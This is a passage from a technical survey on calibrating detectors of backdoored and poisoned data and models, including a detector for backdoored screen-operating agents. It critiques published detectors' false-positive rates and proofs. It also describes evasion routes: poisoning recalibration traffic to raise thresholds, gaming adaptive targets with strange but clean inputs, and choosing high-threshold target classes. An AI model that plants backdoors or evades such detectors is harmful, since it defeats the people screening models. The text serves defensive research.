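They compared this with deletion, and with labelling 50 randomly chosen examples and calibrating on the clean ones among them. The table gives averages over the six image collections for a 1% target. Detection is relative to calibrating on the contaminated set without cleaning it:

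| Method | False-positive rate, 1% contamination | False-positive rate, 3% contamination | False-positive rate, 5% contamination | Relative detection, 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Deleting the highest scores | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Label-Trim, 50 labels | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| 50 random examples, labelled | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
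| All outliers removed | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Deletion exceeded the false-positive limit even though it removed exactly as many examples as there were outliers. Its high detection figure comes mostly from the lower threshold. The 50 random examples were too few for a 1% target, so the detector calibrated on them never raised an alarm. Label-Trim used the same 50 labels and recovered most of the lost detection, although at 5% contamination it could remove at most a third of the 150 outliers.

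Checking only some of the examples could disturb exchangeability. Bashari and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate stays at or below α + 1/(n₀ + 1) if the remaining outliers tend to score high and the number of checks, m, is at most α(n + 1). This limit on m keeps the removed examples above the threshold. With 1,000 examples, it allows 50 checks at a 5% target but only 10 at 1%. The image experiments used 50 labels, above the limit of 30, but the measured rate stayed within the target.

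Label-Trim depends on correct labels, and the inspection study gives reason to doubt that inspectors will provide them. For the set of 980 clean and 20 high-scoring poisoned examples, with a 5% target and 50 checks, perfect labels raise the average false-positive rate from 3.1% back to 5.0%. If the inspectors miss 86% of the poisoned examples, as they did when only the picture had changed, the rate rises only to about 3.3%. Label-Trim is better suited to attacks that people can recognise, such as those with a visible trigger or a wrong label.

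### Discounting high scores in the Certified Backdoor Detector

In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) deliberately discount the highest scores and calculate the effect on false positives. Their Certified Backdoor Detector screens whole image classifiers, so each calibration example is a model. The defender has a small set of clean images but no clean classifiers for the task, so they train some, called shadow models, on those images.

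To score a classifier, the defender takes one image from each class, adds random noise to it many times, and records how often the classifier predicts each class. The defender then averages each class's frequency over all the images, and the largest average is the score. A clean classifier usually keeps predicting each image's own class, so with ten classes the score is near 0.1. A backdoor can make the classifier predict the attacker's target class for noisy images from many classes, which raises the score. The word "certified" refers to a theorem that guarantees detection if the trigger is small enough and withstands noise well enough.

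The shadow models are trained on little data, and some of them get very high scores. Xiang and colleagues therefore treat the m highest of the N calibration scores as outliers. As N grows, their upper bound on the false-positive rate approaches α + (1 − α)m/N, where α is the target rate. With a 5% target and a fifth of the scores treated as outliers, this limit is 24%.

For a finite N, their bound is a Beta distribution. With N = 100 and m = 20, its mean is 25/101, or 24.8%. Even with m = 0, the mean is 6/101, or 5.9%, because their p-value omits the +1 that counts the new example.

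Xiang and colleagues expect the real false-positive rate to be much lower, because classifiers in use are trained on more data than the shadow models and should score lower. This held for traffic signs and house numbers, where the detector flagged no clean classifiers. For classifiers of small photographs, discounting a fifth of the scores raised the measured false-positive rate from 0% to 25%. Average detection across all three datasets rose from 77% to 89%. They describe the increase in false positives as small, which does not fit the rise to 25% for the photographs.

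Reducing the number of shadow models from 100 to 10 changed detection little. But an ordinary conformal threshold for a 5% false-positive target needs at least 19 calibration examples. With ten models and the top two discounted, the detector flags any classifier that scores above the other eight. A clean classifier exchangeable with the shadow models would be flagged 27% of the time (3 in 11).

### Testing a source for poison

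A defender who already has some trusted data can use it to test a new source. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (Vejling, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test for a data buyer, such as a hospital that wants X-ray images from other hospitals. The buyer takes a small sample from each seller and computes a conformal p-value for every example in it. About half the p-values of clean examples should exceed 0.5. If far fewer do, the buyer rejects the seller.

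The test limits the chance of wrongly rejecting a seller whose contamination is within a chosen level, so a pass is weak evidence that the data are clean. If 2 examples in a sample of 100 are poisoned and have very low p-values, the expected number of p-values above 0.5 falls from 50 to 49, while chance alone moves the count by about 5. Vejling and colleagues designed the procedure for honest sellers whose data are unintentionally biased, and it is better at detecting a broad mismatch than a few planted examples.

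Esfandiari and colleagues propose the Conformal Separability Test for a data source that was once clean but may since have been poisoned. The test needs an earlier version of the dataset that is known to be clean. The defender trains one model on that version and another on the current one, then uses each model to compute a conformal p-value for every possible label of a given input. For each label, the defender keeps the lower of the two p-values, then takes the highest of these across all labels. If the result is at or below a chosen level ε, no label is plausible under both versions, and the test flags the input.

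For example, a picture of a stop sign with a trigger might get p-values of 0.60 for "stop" and 0.01 for "speed limit" under the clean version, and 0.02 and 0.70 under the poisoned version. The lower value is 0.02 for "stop" and 0.01 for "speed limit". The higher of these is 0.02, which is below ε = 5%, so the test flags the picture. Without the trigger, both versions would give "stop" a high p-value and the picture would pass.

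Esfandiari and colleagues tried the test on 500 clean and 500 poisoned images kept out of training. At ε = 5% and the highest poisoning rate they used, it missed 1.4% of the poisoned photographs and flagged 1.6% of the clean ones. For traffic signs, it missed 1.7% and flagged none of the clean images. Against a subtler attack, which altered training images so that the model would misclassify one chosen picture, the test missed 9% and had a false-positive rate of 3%.

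The theory behind the test is weaker than these results. If two clean datasets are independent, the test flags a clean input with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% at ε = 5%. But two versions of one dataset share most of their examples, so they are not independent. Esfandiari and colleagues also prove that every effective attack is detectable, but this follows largely from their definition of "effective". An attack is effective only if the attacker's label is implausible under the clean version and every other label is implausible under the poisoned version, so the two versions already have no plausible label in common.

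The test is also informative only when the input carries the trigger. To build a fresh calibration set, the defender would have to run the test on every candidate example from the later version and discard those it flags, some of which would be clean. If the 1.6% of clean photographs that the test flagged also had the highest suspicion scores, discarding them would raise the false-positive rate at a 1% target to about 2.6%.

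## Matching the calibration set to the inputs being screened

A calibration set can be free of poison and still differ from the clean inputs that the detector will screen. The threshold then gives the wrong false-positive rate, and collecting more examples of the same kind does not correct it.

Suppose a detector screens inputs from two classes and, at some threshold, flags 1% of clean inputs in class A and 21% of those in class B. If 80% of the calibration examples belong to class A and 20% to class B, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%, so calibrating to a 5% target will give a threshold close to this one. If live inputs are 20% class A and 80% class B, the detector will flag about 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 21% = 17% of the clean ones. A larger calibration set with the same class mix would only bring the live rate closer to 17%.

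The defender would do far better with 100 examples in the right mix than with 10,000 in the wrong one. The range in the second row assumes that scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation:

| Calibration set | Average false-positive rate on live inputs | Middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, same mix as live inputs | 4.95% | 2.0% to 8.9% |
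| 10,000 examples, opposite mix | 17% | 16% to 18% |

Fewer than one in 10,000 of the small matched sets would give a rate as high as 17%. Applying the binomial rule to the large set lowers its live rate only to about 16%, because the rule allows for bad luck in drawing the examples, which is slight with 10,000 of them.

A mismatch can also make the threshold too high. If class B dominates the calibration set and class A dominates the live inputs, the same normal distributions give a false-positive rate of about 1.3%. Reviewers would see few false alarms, but the detector would miss attacks that a threshold set for a 5% rate would catch.

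### How far a mismatch can move the rate

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the error that a mismatch can add. They use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For a backdoor detector, their result becomes

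false-positive rate ≤ α + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1).

The n calibration scores followed by the new clean score form a list, and dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of that list and its distribution after the new score and the ith score are swapped. If the examples are exchangeable, every dᵢ is 0 and the ordinary guarantee holds. If they are independent, dᵢ is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of the ith example and the new input. The bound doesn't shrink as n grows, because each new example adds a term to the sum.

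A simpler bound, α + d, holds when the score is fixed and the calibration examples are independent draws from one source. The probability of any event, including a score above the threshold, differs by at most d between calibration and live inputs. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) states this bound but notes that d is impractical to estimate without knowing the two distributions.

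Both bounds are loose for large mismatches. In the two-class example, an input belongs to class B with probability 20% in one source and 80% in the other, so d is at least 0.6, and exactly 0.6 if the classes are otherwise unchanged. At 0.6, the simpler bound is 65% and the more general one about 89%, while the actual rate is 17%. Barber and colleagues stress that the bounds also hold with distances between scores, which can be much smaller because a score doesn't reflect most features of an input. Under the normal distributions above, the distance between scores is 0.33, which lowers the simpler bound to 38%.

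The bound is more useful when the mismatch is small and the defender knows its size. If a new group of users sends 3% of the clean inputs and the rest match the calibration set, d is at most 0.03. A detector with a 1% target then flags at most 4% of clean inputs, even if it flags everything the new group sends.

*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This distance is never larger than total variation and is often much smaller. In one of the paper's examples, the total-variation bound allows an error approaching 2, which is useless for a probability, but the new bound still supports a prediction interval with 90% coverage in large samples.

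The defender can estimate this distance from scores alone, but a low false-positive target requires a precise estimate, which takes many clean inputs. By the DKW inequality, even estimating the cumulative distribution of live scores to within two percentage points everywhere, with 95% confidence, takes about 4,600 clean live inputs, which the defender could instead use directly for calibration.

### Calibrating each class separately

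When the class mix differs from the calibration set's, the defender can set a separate threshold for each class, a method known as Mondrian conformal prediction. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the usual ranking argument within each group to prove that each group meets the target on average, and so does any mixture of groups. In the two-class example, the detector would flag 5% of each class, so a change in the mix would not change the overall rate.

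The cost is that each class needs its own calibration set. Ten classes that share 100 examples equally have ten each, and a 5% target requires at least 19, so the detector never raises an alarm. For ten equally represented classes, the total requirements are:

| Aim for each class | Total examples, α = 5% | Total examples, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms are possible | 190 | 990 |
| Guarantee for that class's calibration set, δ = 5% | 590 | 2,990 |
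| Relative spread of 10% | 20,000 | 100,000 |

The second row allows each class a 5% chance of exceeding the target. Dividing δ by ten limits the chance that any of the ten classes exceeds it to 5%, but raises the totals to 1,040 and 5,280. Rare classes require more draws if the defender samples at random. Collecting 19 examples of a class that makes up 1% of the data takes about 1,900 draws on average.

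Classes with similar score distributions can share a threshold if the defender chooses the groups using data separate from the calibration set. If the ten classes form two such groups, 100 examples are enough to raise alarms at a 5% false-positive rate.

The defender doesn't know the true class of a new input but can group inputs by the model's predicted class. The guarantee holds for clean inputs if the defender groups the calibration examples the same way. But the model usually assigns a poisoned input to the attacker's target class. An attacker who knows this can target a class whose clean inputs score high, since its threshold is also high. In the two-class example, calibrating separately raises the threshold for class B, so more attacks aimed at B would pass.

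Another option is to keep one threshold and adjust the mix of classes in the calibration set. Lin and colleagues propose storing a small, balanced set of clean examples and resampling it to match the local class distribution. This corrects the overall false-positive rate but does not equalise the rates between classes. They also warn that unrepresentative calibration examples can cause uneven false positives, especially for underrepresented groups.

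Resampling can't create new examples. In one imbalanced setting, a single class is 100 times as large as each of the other nine and makes up 92% of the data. A balanced store of 100 images contains only ten from that class. The defender can draw those ten repeatedly until the resampled set again contains 100 images, but the copies add no information about how high clean scores in that class can go.

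### Weighting the calibration examples

Importance weighting corrects the mix without copying examples. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each example by its probability under the live distribution divided by its probability under the calibration distribution. In the two-class example, class A examples get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and class B examples get 0.8/0.2 = 4.

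*ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, credits Jin and Candès with the corresponding p-value for outlier detection:

p = (w + H) / (w + W)

Here w is the weight of the new input, H is the total weight of the calibration examples that score at least as high, and W is the total weight of all calibration examples. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

To see why weighting works, suppose someone shuffles the n calibration inputs together with the new one, so the defender no longer knows which is new. If all n + 1 inputs are exchangeable, each is the new one with probability 1/(n + 1). If the live source produces some kinds of input more often than the calibration source does, those inputs are more likely to be the new one, in proportion to their weights. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities over the inputs that score at least as high as the new one,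 so a clean input has p ≤ α with probability at most α.

The live distribution is usually unknown, so the defender has to estimate the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from live ones. If the classifier assigns an input a probability q of being live, that input's weight is q/(1 − q). Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the p-value.

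"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. A quarter of the data served for calibration, and some test points were selected unevenly to create a shift. With a target error rate of 10%, the average rate over 5,000 random splits was 9.8% without the shift and 17.8% with it. Weighting the calibration points lowered the shifted rate to 9.2% with the correct weights and 9.0% with estimated ones. These inputs had only five features, far fewer than an image or a document, and estimating weights is much harder in high dimensions.

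Weighting makes the result less stable because a few examples carry most of the weight. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

With 800 examples of class A and 200 of class B, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 3,250, so n_eff is about 308, less than a third of the calibration set's actual size. Tibshirani and colleagues checked the formula by running the unweighted method on n_eff examples without a shift. The spread of its error rates closely matched that of the weighted method.

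The smallest possible p-value also changes, to w/(w + W), so an input with a large weight can't have a very low p-value, however suspicious its score. At a 1% target, the detector can flag a class B input only if 4/(4 + W) is at most 1%, which requires about 396 calibration examples instead of 99.

Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, show how much this can reduce detection. They compared weighted and unweighted tests on nine outlier datasets, aiming to keep false alarms to 10% of all alarms, which requires smaller p-values than a fixed 10% false-positive target. On five datasets, with between 106 and 703 calibration examples, the standard weighted test detected nothing. On one of these, with 178 examples, the unweighted test detected 28% of outliers. Randomising the weighted p-value raised detection to only 9% on that dataset, because an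 outlier with a large weight can still randomly receive a high p-value.

Their alternative fits a smooth curve to the weighted scores and takes the p-value from the curve's tail, which detected 35% of outliers on the same dataset. But the smoothed p-value has no guarantee at any fixed sample size, and at a low false-positive target, its accuracy depends on how well the curve fits a tail with few examples. Gao and colleagues had the same problem when they fitted a normal distribution to STRIP's scores.

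Estimating the weights can also hide poisoned inputs from a backdoor detector. If some live inputs carry a trigger and no calibration input does, the classifier that estimates the weights may learn to recognise the trigger and give poisoned inputs very large weights. For example, if the calibration weights add up to 1,000 and the classifier gives an input a 99% probability of being live, the input's weight is 99 and its p-value is at least 99/1,099, or 9%, so the detector could not flag it at a 5% target. Hennhöfer and Preisach cap extreme weights at the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would reduce this effect but makes the correction inexact. A safer choice is to estimate weights from features that a trigger is unlikely to affect, such as the language of a request or the type of device.

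Weighting can help only with inputs that the calibration source can produce. Hennhöfer and colleagues include this condition in the weighted method of their nonconform package. If a company launches its service in a new country and has no calibration examples in the local language, it has nothing to weight and must collect new examples.

A defender with a small clean sample of live inputs can check the weights. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) proposes using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the weighted calibration scores with the live scores. If the weights are right, both sets of scores estimate the same distribution. If the distributions differ, the test will detect the difference once both samples are large enough, but with a few dozen live inputs, passing the test is only weak evidence that the weights are right.

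### Drift and recalibration

Live inputs also change over time, as apps are redesigned and new users arrive. In data on Australian electricity use, Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below its 90% target for a long period. They propose giving older examples less weight, without estimating any distribution. The defender fixes a number ρ in advance, just below 1. The new input gets weight 1, the most recent calibration example gets ρ, the one before it gets ρ², and so on. If the inputs don't drift, the guarantee still holds exactly, which is not true with estimated importance weights.

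ρ limits how low the false-positive target can usefully be set, however many examples the defender keeps. The smallest possible p-value is always above 1 − ρ, so with ρ = 0.99 a detector with a 1% target never raises an alarm. With ρ = 0.999 and a very long record, the smallest p-value is about 0.1% and the effective sample size is about 2,000.

A simpler method is to recalibrate regularly on a window of recent inputs. A short window contains few examples, while a long one includes outdated ones. Suppose reviewers can confirm 50 clean inputs a day, the target is 5%, and drift raises the false-positive rate of any fixed threshold by 0.1 percentage points a day. On the day of recalibration, the errors are about:

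| Window | Examples | Average excess from drift | Standard deviation from sampling | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 200 | 0.2 points | 1.53 points | 1.5 points |
| 12 days | 600 | 0.6 points | 0.89 points | 1.1 points |
| 20 days | 1,000 | 1.0 points | 0.69 points | 1.2 points |
| 60 days | 3,000 | 3.0 points | 0.40 points | 3.0 points |

The last column is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. The best window here is about 12 days, and keeping five times as many examples nearly triples the error.

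Recalibrating on recent traffic can add poisoned inputs to the calibration set, which raise the threshold so that the detector misses later attacks. Using only the inputs that the detector passed removes the highest clean scores and so lowers the threshold. With a 5% target and no change in the traffic, the first recalibration on passed inputs would raise the false-positive rate to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, and the second to 14.3%. Reviewers therefore need to check the flagged inputs and return the false alarms to the calibration set.

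Barber and colleagues also describe an online method by Gibbs and Candès that adjusts the target itself, lowering the target used for the next input when recent errors are too frequent and raising it when they are too rare. For a backdoor detector, reviewers would have to decide whether each alarm was false. An attacker could exploit the method by sending strange but clean inputs before the real attack, causing false alarms that raise the threshold.

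*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes a more general objection to reweighting against an attacker. It studies a model that answers the same questions during calibration and in use, but in use an attacker adds a transcript of messages from peers. Although the transcript changes the model's behavior, the questions are the same, so every importance weight is 1 and reweighting has no effect. Treating the transcript as part of the input doesn't solve the problem. The attacker can change it after seeing the defender's estimate, so there is no fixed live distribution to match.

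A change to the deployed model also changes the scores while leaving the inputs and their weights the same. The defender can easily correct for this by running the stored calibration examples through the new model and recomputing the threshold. This requires no new examples unless some of the old ones were used to train the new model.

### Examples the model trained on

When a detector screens a training set, the scoring model has usually been trained on the examples being screened but not on the calibration examples. Predictions are often steadier on examples the model has seen, so RPP, the detector of Lin and colleagues, can flag too many clean examples.

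Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution and training on an example raises its score by half a standard deviation. A threshold set to flag 5% of unseen clean examples would flag 12.6% of the clean training examples, and one set to flag 1% would flag 3.4%. A detector that treats large prediction errors as suspicious would instead raise too few alarms and miss more attacks.

This difference disappears if the preliminary model is also trained on the calibration examples. Those examples must come from the same source as the clean examples under inspection and get the same augmentation and number of passes through the data. The training procedure must also treat all examples alike, a condition that Barber and colleagues state for full conformal prediction. A randomised procedure meets this condition if reordering the examples doesn't change the distribution of possible models. Adding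 100 calibration examples to a training set of 50,000 increases its size by only 0.2%.

The defender can also score every example with a model that was not trained on it. To do this, the defender divides the suspect dataset into five parts, trains five models, each on four of the parts, and uses each model to score the remaining part and the calibration examples. Each part gets its own threshold. This takes five training runs instead of one, and each model has to learn the backdoor from the four parts it is trained on.

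The calibration examples for a deployed model should be ones it was not trained on, because most live inputs were not in its training data either. Calibrating a downloaded model on its published training data would therefore be a mistake.

The same difference can affect a detector's measured detection rate. Kou and colleagues took their clean test steps from recordings the agent had not trained on, but made their triggered steps from screenshots in the training recordings. They acknowledge that the two groups therefore differ in more than the trigger. If the agent's internal state differs between familiar and unfamiliar screens, detection could look easier or harder in the test than it would be in use.

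### Clustered examples

When inputs from one user, app or document partly resemble each other, the effective number of examples lies between the number of groups and the total. A standard formula from survey statistics puts it at

n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of examples per group and r is the correlation, within a group, between whether one example scores above the threshold and whether another does. With ten examples from each of 100 users, the effective number is 1,000 if r = 0, about 357 if r = 0.2, and 100 if r = 1. A moderate correlation is therefore enough to remove almost two thirds of the benefit.

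The defender also has to decide which new inputs the guarantee should cover. To cover inputs from new users, the defender can pick one example at random from each calibration user. If the users are exchangeable, these 100 examples and a random input from a new user are exchangeable too, so the average guarantee holds exactly. This leaves the other 900 examples unused. Barber and colleagues mention work by Dunn and co-authors on sharing information across groups in this kind of data.

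This choice also counts each user equally. If a few users send most of the requests, a threshold that flags 1% of a typical user's inputs could flag a much larger share of all requests. To control the reviewers' workload, a defender should weight users by how many requests they send, which again reduces the effective sample size.

If the same users keep returning, their earlier inputs match their later ones well, so the defender can calibrate on a random sample of past requests. A guarantee for each user would require a separate threshold and calibration set, just as it does for classes.

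Grouping also matters when the defender checks the detector on clean data. The test set should contain apps that are absent from the calibration set, because otherwise the test may miss a problem with new apps. The margin of error must also account for the grouping. Kou and colleagues pooled 6,255 test results from 20 random splits, but these came from only 1,526 different steps in 427 apps. For one family of triggers, treating the results as independent gave a 95% interval of 0.6% to 1.1% for the false-positive rate. Resampling whole apps widened the interval to between 0.53% and 1.21%.

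## Measured false-positive rates in two detectors tested at several calibration sizes

Lin and colleagues tested the detector RPP, and Kou and colleagues tested IDEA, each with calibration sets of several sizes, and measured how often the detectors flagged clean inputs. With 100 clean examples and a 5% target, RPP flagged between 1.2% and 31.2% of clean images. IDEA, with a 1% target, flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of clean steps. These rates vary by chance with both the calibration set and the test, so the first step is to work out how far chance alone could move them from their targets.

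### How to judge a measured rate

To measure a false-positive rate, the defender runs the detector on m clean inputs that were not used for fitting or calibration and counts the alarms. The Clopper–Pearson interval converts a count of x alarms into a range for the detector's true false-positive rate at its calibrated threshold. The lower limit is the false-positive rate that would produce x or more alarms with probability 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate that would produce x or fewer with the same probability. The range contains the true rate in at least 95% of tests.

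For 22 alarms among 1,000 clean inputs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4% to 3.3%. Even if 300 clean inputs set off no alarms, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/300) = 1.2%, so 300 inputs are too few to confirm a 1% target.

The interval describes one threshold and can't show whether the calibration worked as intended, because even correct calibration produces some thresholds with a high true false-positive rate. To check the procedure, the defender needs the distribution of x over both the calibration set and the test set, which a counting argument provides.

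Sort the n calibration scores and the m fresh scores together from highest to lowest. If all the examples are exchangeable and no scores are equal, each of the C(n + m, m) ways of placing the fresh scores in this order is equally likely. The threshold is the ℓth highest calibration score. Exactly x alarms occur when x fresh scores and the other ℓ − 1 high calibration scores lie above it, in any order, and all the remaining scores lie below it, also in any order. Therefore

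P(x alarms) = C(x + ℓ − 1, x) × C(m − x + n − ℓ, m − x) / C(n + m, m).

This is the beta-binomial distribution, which Marques F. derives for conformal prediction. It also results from drawing the true rate from the Beta distribution and then drawing the number of alarms at that rate. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) points out that a small test set makes the measured rate vary more than it would under the Beta distribution alone.

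Suppose the 22 alarms came from a detector with 199 calibration examples and a 1% target. The Clopper–Pearson interval excludes 1%, so this threshold is probably too low. But under the beta-binomial distribution, 8% of correct calibrations would produce 22 or more alarms, so the result is only weak evidence of a mistake. Random variation in the test inputs alone would give the measured rate a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. Variation between calibration sets raises this to 0.77 points, and testing more inputs cannot bring it below 0.70.

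*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends a stronger check. The defender repeatedly splits one pool of clean data into calibration and test parts, averages the measured false-positive rates, and compares the average with simulated beta-binomial results. A clear difference probably means the implementation is faulty. With 100 random splits in the example above, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.08 points. However, random splitting makes the two parts exchangeable, so a detector can pass this check and still have the wrong rate on inputs from other sources.

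### RPP's score and measured rates

RPP's score for an image x measures how far random noise moves the preliminary model's predicted probabilities:

RPP(x) = (1/J) Σⱼ maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + εⱼ)|

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, εⱼ is the jth draw of noise, and J is 3 in most experiments. If one draw changes the probabilities of three classes from 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the largest change is 0.30. RPP(x) is the average of these largest changes over the J draws. Low values are suspicious, so the suspicion score is −RPP(x).

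Lin and colleagues designed RPP for datasets with classes of very different sizes. They describe the imbalance by the ratio of the largest class to the smallest and tested ratios from 1 to 200. In most experiments, nine of the ten classes were equally small, and the attacker relabelled poisoned images from these classes as the large one. The main experiments used 100 calibration images and a 5% target. The next table gives the range of results over the imbalance ratios for four image collections, along with results for calibration sets that had the same imbalance as the data:

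| Image collection | Detection rate, main experiments | False-positive rate, main experiments | Detection rate, calibration set with the same imbalance | False-positive rate, calibration set with the same imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.8% to 100% | 1.2% to 23.9% | 89.7% to 100% | 2.9% to 11.6% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 90.4% to 99.9% | 5.9% to 29.6% | 86.1% to 98.0% | 3.0% to 12.4% |
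| TinyImageNet | 99.3% to 100% | 2.0% to 31.2% | 85.7% to 100% | 1.7% to 4.7% |
| ImageNet10 | 84.5% to 96.7% | 11.6% to 24.6% | 82.6% to 97.8% | 7.3% to 13.7% |

Chance cannot explain the rates in the main experiments. Ramos and colleagues use the Beta distribution as a benchmark and measure how far data depart from independence by how much the results differ from it. For RPP with 100 images, the benchmark has parameters 6 and 95, a mean of 5.9% and a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. A rate of 31.2% is nearly 11 standard deviations above that mean and would occur about once in ten billion calibration sets. A rate as low as 1.2%, the lowest observed, would occur about once in 700. Lin and colleagues also averaged their results over several runs, which should have brought them closer to 5.9%.

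Other experiments with 100 images gave similar results. With a different network, VGG16, the false-positive rate on TinyImageNet reached 36.6%. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a naturally imbalanced collection of species photographs, it ranged from 10.9% to 24.3% across six attacks. Lin and colleagues describe some of these rates as relatively low, although they are several times the target.

### More calibration images

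Lin and colleagues then varied the calibration set from 100 to 1,000 images. The detection rate barely changed, and they concluded that a small set is enough. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the detection rate stayed near 100% and the false-positive rate generally fell as the set grew.

Some fall is built into RPP's rule, which rounds the rank of the threshold up. If the calibration images match the clean images under inspection, the rate should behave as follows:

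| Calibration images | Average rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9% | 2.3 points |
| 200 | 5.5% | 1.6 points |
| 400 | 5.2% | 1.1 points |
| 600 | 5.2% | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 0.7 points |

A steady detection rate shows that most poisoned images score well beyond the threshold, so small changes to it do not affect their detection. It does not show whether clean images are flagged at the intended rate. The thresholds that produced excess false positives in the main experiments also raised the detection rates, because a threshold that flags 30% of clean images catches more poisoned ones than a threshold that flags 5%. On TinyImageNet, using calibration sets with the same imbalance reduced the highest false-positive rate from 31.2% to 4.7%, but also reduced the lowest detection rate from 99.3% to 85.7%.

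### Which calibration images RPP used

Lin and colleagues' descriptions of their calibration set are hard to reconcile. In their experimental setup, the clean images come from the same distribution as the imbalanced training data. Their method section, however, proposes a balanced store of clean images, resampled to match the local class mix. An appendix separately tests a calibration set with the training data's imbalance and concludes that RPP works equally well with balanced and imbalanced sets. A separate test makes sense only if the main experiments used balanced sets, but this inference contradicts the experimental setup.

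If the inference is right, the mismatch in class mix could explain much of the excess. A model trained mostly on one class tends to keep predicting that class, so its predictions for clean images from that class may stay the same under noise. Lin and colleagues give this reason for the false alarms of a rival detector, SCALE-UP, on imbalanced data. The scale of RPP's score also depends heavily on the imbalance, with a threshold of around 0.5 for balanced data and around 0.001 at an imbalance ratio of 200.

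At a ratio of 100, the large class makes up 92% of the data but only ten of the 100 balanced calibration images. In the extreme case where every clean image from that class is steadier than every clean image from the other classes, RPP's threshold would be the sixth-lowest of those ten images' scores. RPP would then flag 6/11 of the large class, or about 50% of all clean images.

The tests with the same imbalance partly support this explanation. Across all 24 combinations of image collection and ratio, including MNIST, the false-positive rate averages 6.1%, close to the 5.9% expected with 100 images. But the 24 rates have a standard deviation of 3.7 points, more than the 2.3 expected for single calibration sets, and all five ImageNet10 rates are above 7%.

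Class mix does not explain another set of results. On the small photographs, Lin and colleagues tried ten attacks at five ratios. The false-positive rate averaged 11.3% in the original comparison and 10.9% with calibration sets that had the same imbalance, so correcting the class mix hardly helped. The highest rate with the corrected sets was 23.0%. On balanced data, which needs no correction, the rate averaged 9.1% across the ten attacks and reached 19.6% for one of them. With another network, DenseNet161, the rate on balanced photographs was 18.3%. Under the Beta distribution, a rate that high would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 calibration sets.

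A second possible cause is that the preliminary model trains on the images under inspection but not on the calibration images. If so, longer training should make the inspected images steadier and raise the false-positive rate. In the one experiment that varied the length of training, the rate on balanced photographs instead fell from 9.8% after 20 passes through the data to 6.3% after 50 and 4.5% after 100. At a ratio of 200, it rose slightly, from 14.4% to 15.4%. The cause of the remaining excess is therefore unknown.

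In one test, Lin and colleagues took the calibration and test images from the same 1,000 clean photographs, so the two sets certainly matched. They drew between 100 and 600 photographs for calibration, measured the false-positive rate on the rest, and repeated this 300 times. For a 5% target, the reported rates were between 4.0% and 5.5%, all below their theoretical bound. This suggests that the large deviations elsewhere come from differences between the calibration and inspected images rather than from the threshold formula.

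Lin and colleagues label these figures as 95th percentiles over the 300 repetitions, but the five values reported for 100 calibration images range from 4.0% to 5.5%, and a 95th percentile should be about 10%. The values look more like averages, but an average over 300 splits should be within about 0.3 points of 5.9%.

### Errors in RPP's proofs

According to one of RPP's theorems, a clean image passes with probability at least 95.99% when there are 100 calibration images and the target is 5%. This contradicts the rank argument, and the theorem's proof contains two mistakes.

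First, the proof miscounts ranks. Of the n + 1 gaps around the n sorted calibration scores, n + 1 − k lie above the kth lowest score, but the proof uses n + 2 − k. With a single calibration score (n = k = 1), its formula gives a probability of 2/2 = 1 that the new score is higher, but the correct probability is 1/2.

Second, the proof reverses an inequality when it removes the rounding. With k = 6, the proof's count gives 96/101 = 95.05%, which is already below its stated lower limit of 95.99%. The correct count gives 95/101 = 94.06%.

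Lin and colleagues count ranks correctly in their proof of the bound α + 1/(n + 1), but they present the average false-positive rate over calibration sets as the rate for a given set. A few lines later, they correctly state that the rate varies between sets and follows a Beta distribution. Their conclusion that the rate for a single set settles near α as n grows is correct if the calibration images match the inspected ones.

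The proof of RPP's certified detection theorem also doesn't establish the stated guarantee, which is that RPP will detect a poisoned image if the trigger is larger than a certain size. The proof starts from an upper limit on the poisoned image's score, which Lin and colleagues estimate by the detection threshold, and derives a minimum trigger size from it. This shows that any trigger RPP detects must be larger than that minimum, but it doesn't rule out RPP missing other triggers that are also larger.

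### How IDEA scores a step

IDEA checks whether an agent that operates a screen is still following its instruction. When a backdoor takes over, the instruction loses influence on the agent's action, or some unrelated part of the screen gains it. IDEA tests for both by changing the input and observing the agent's decision state, which is its internal state just before it produces an action:

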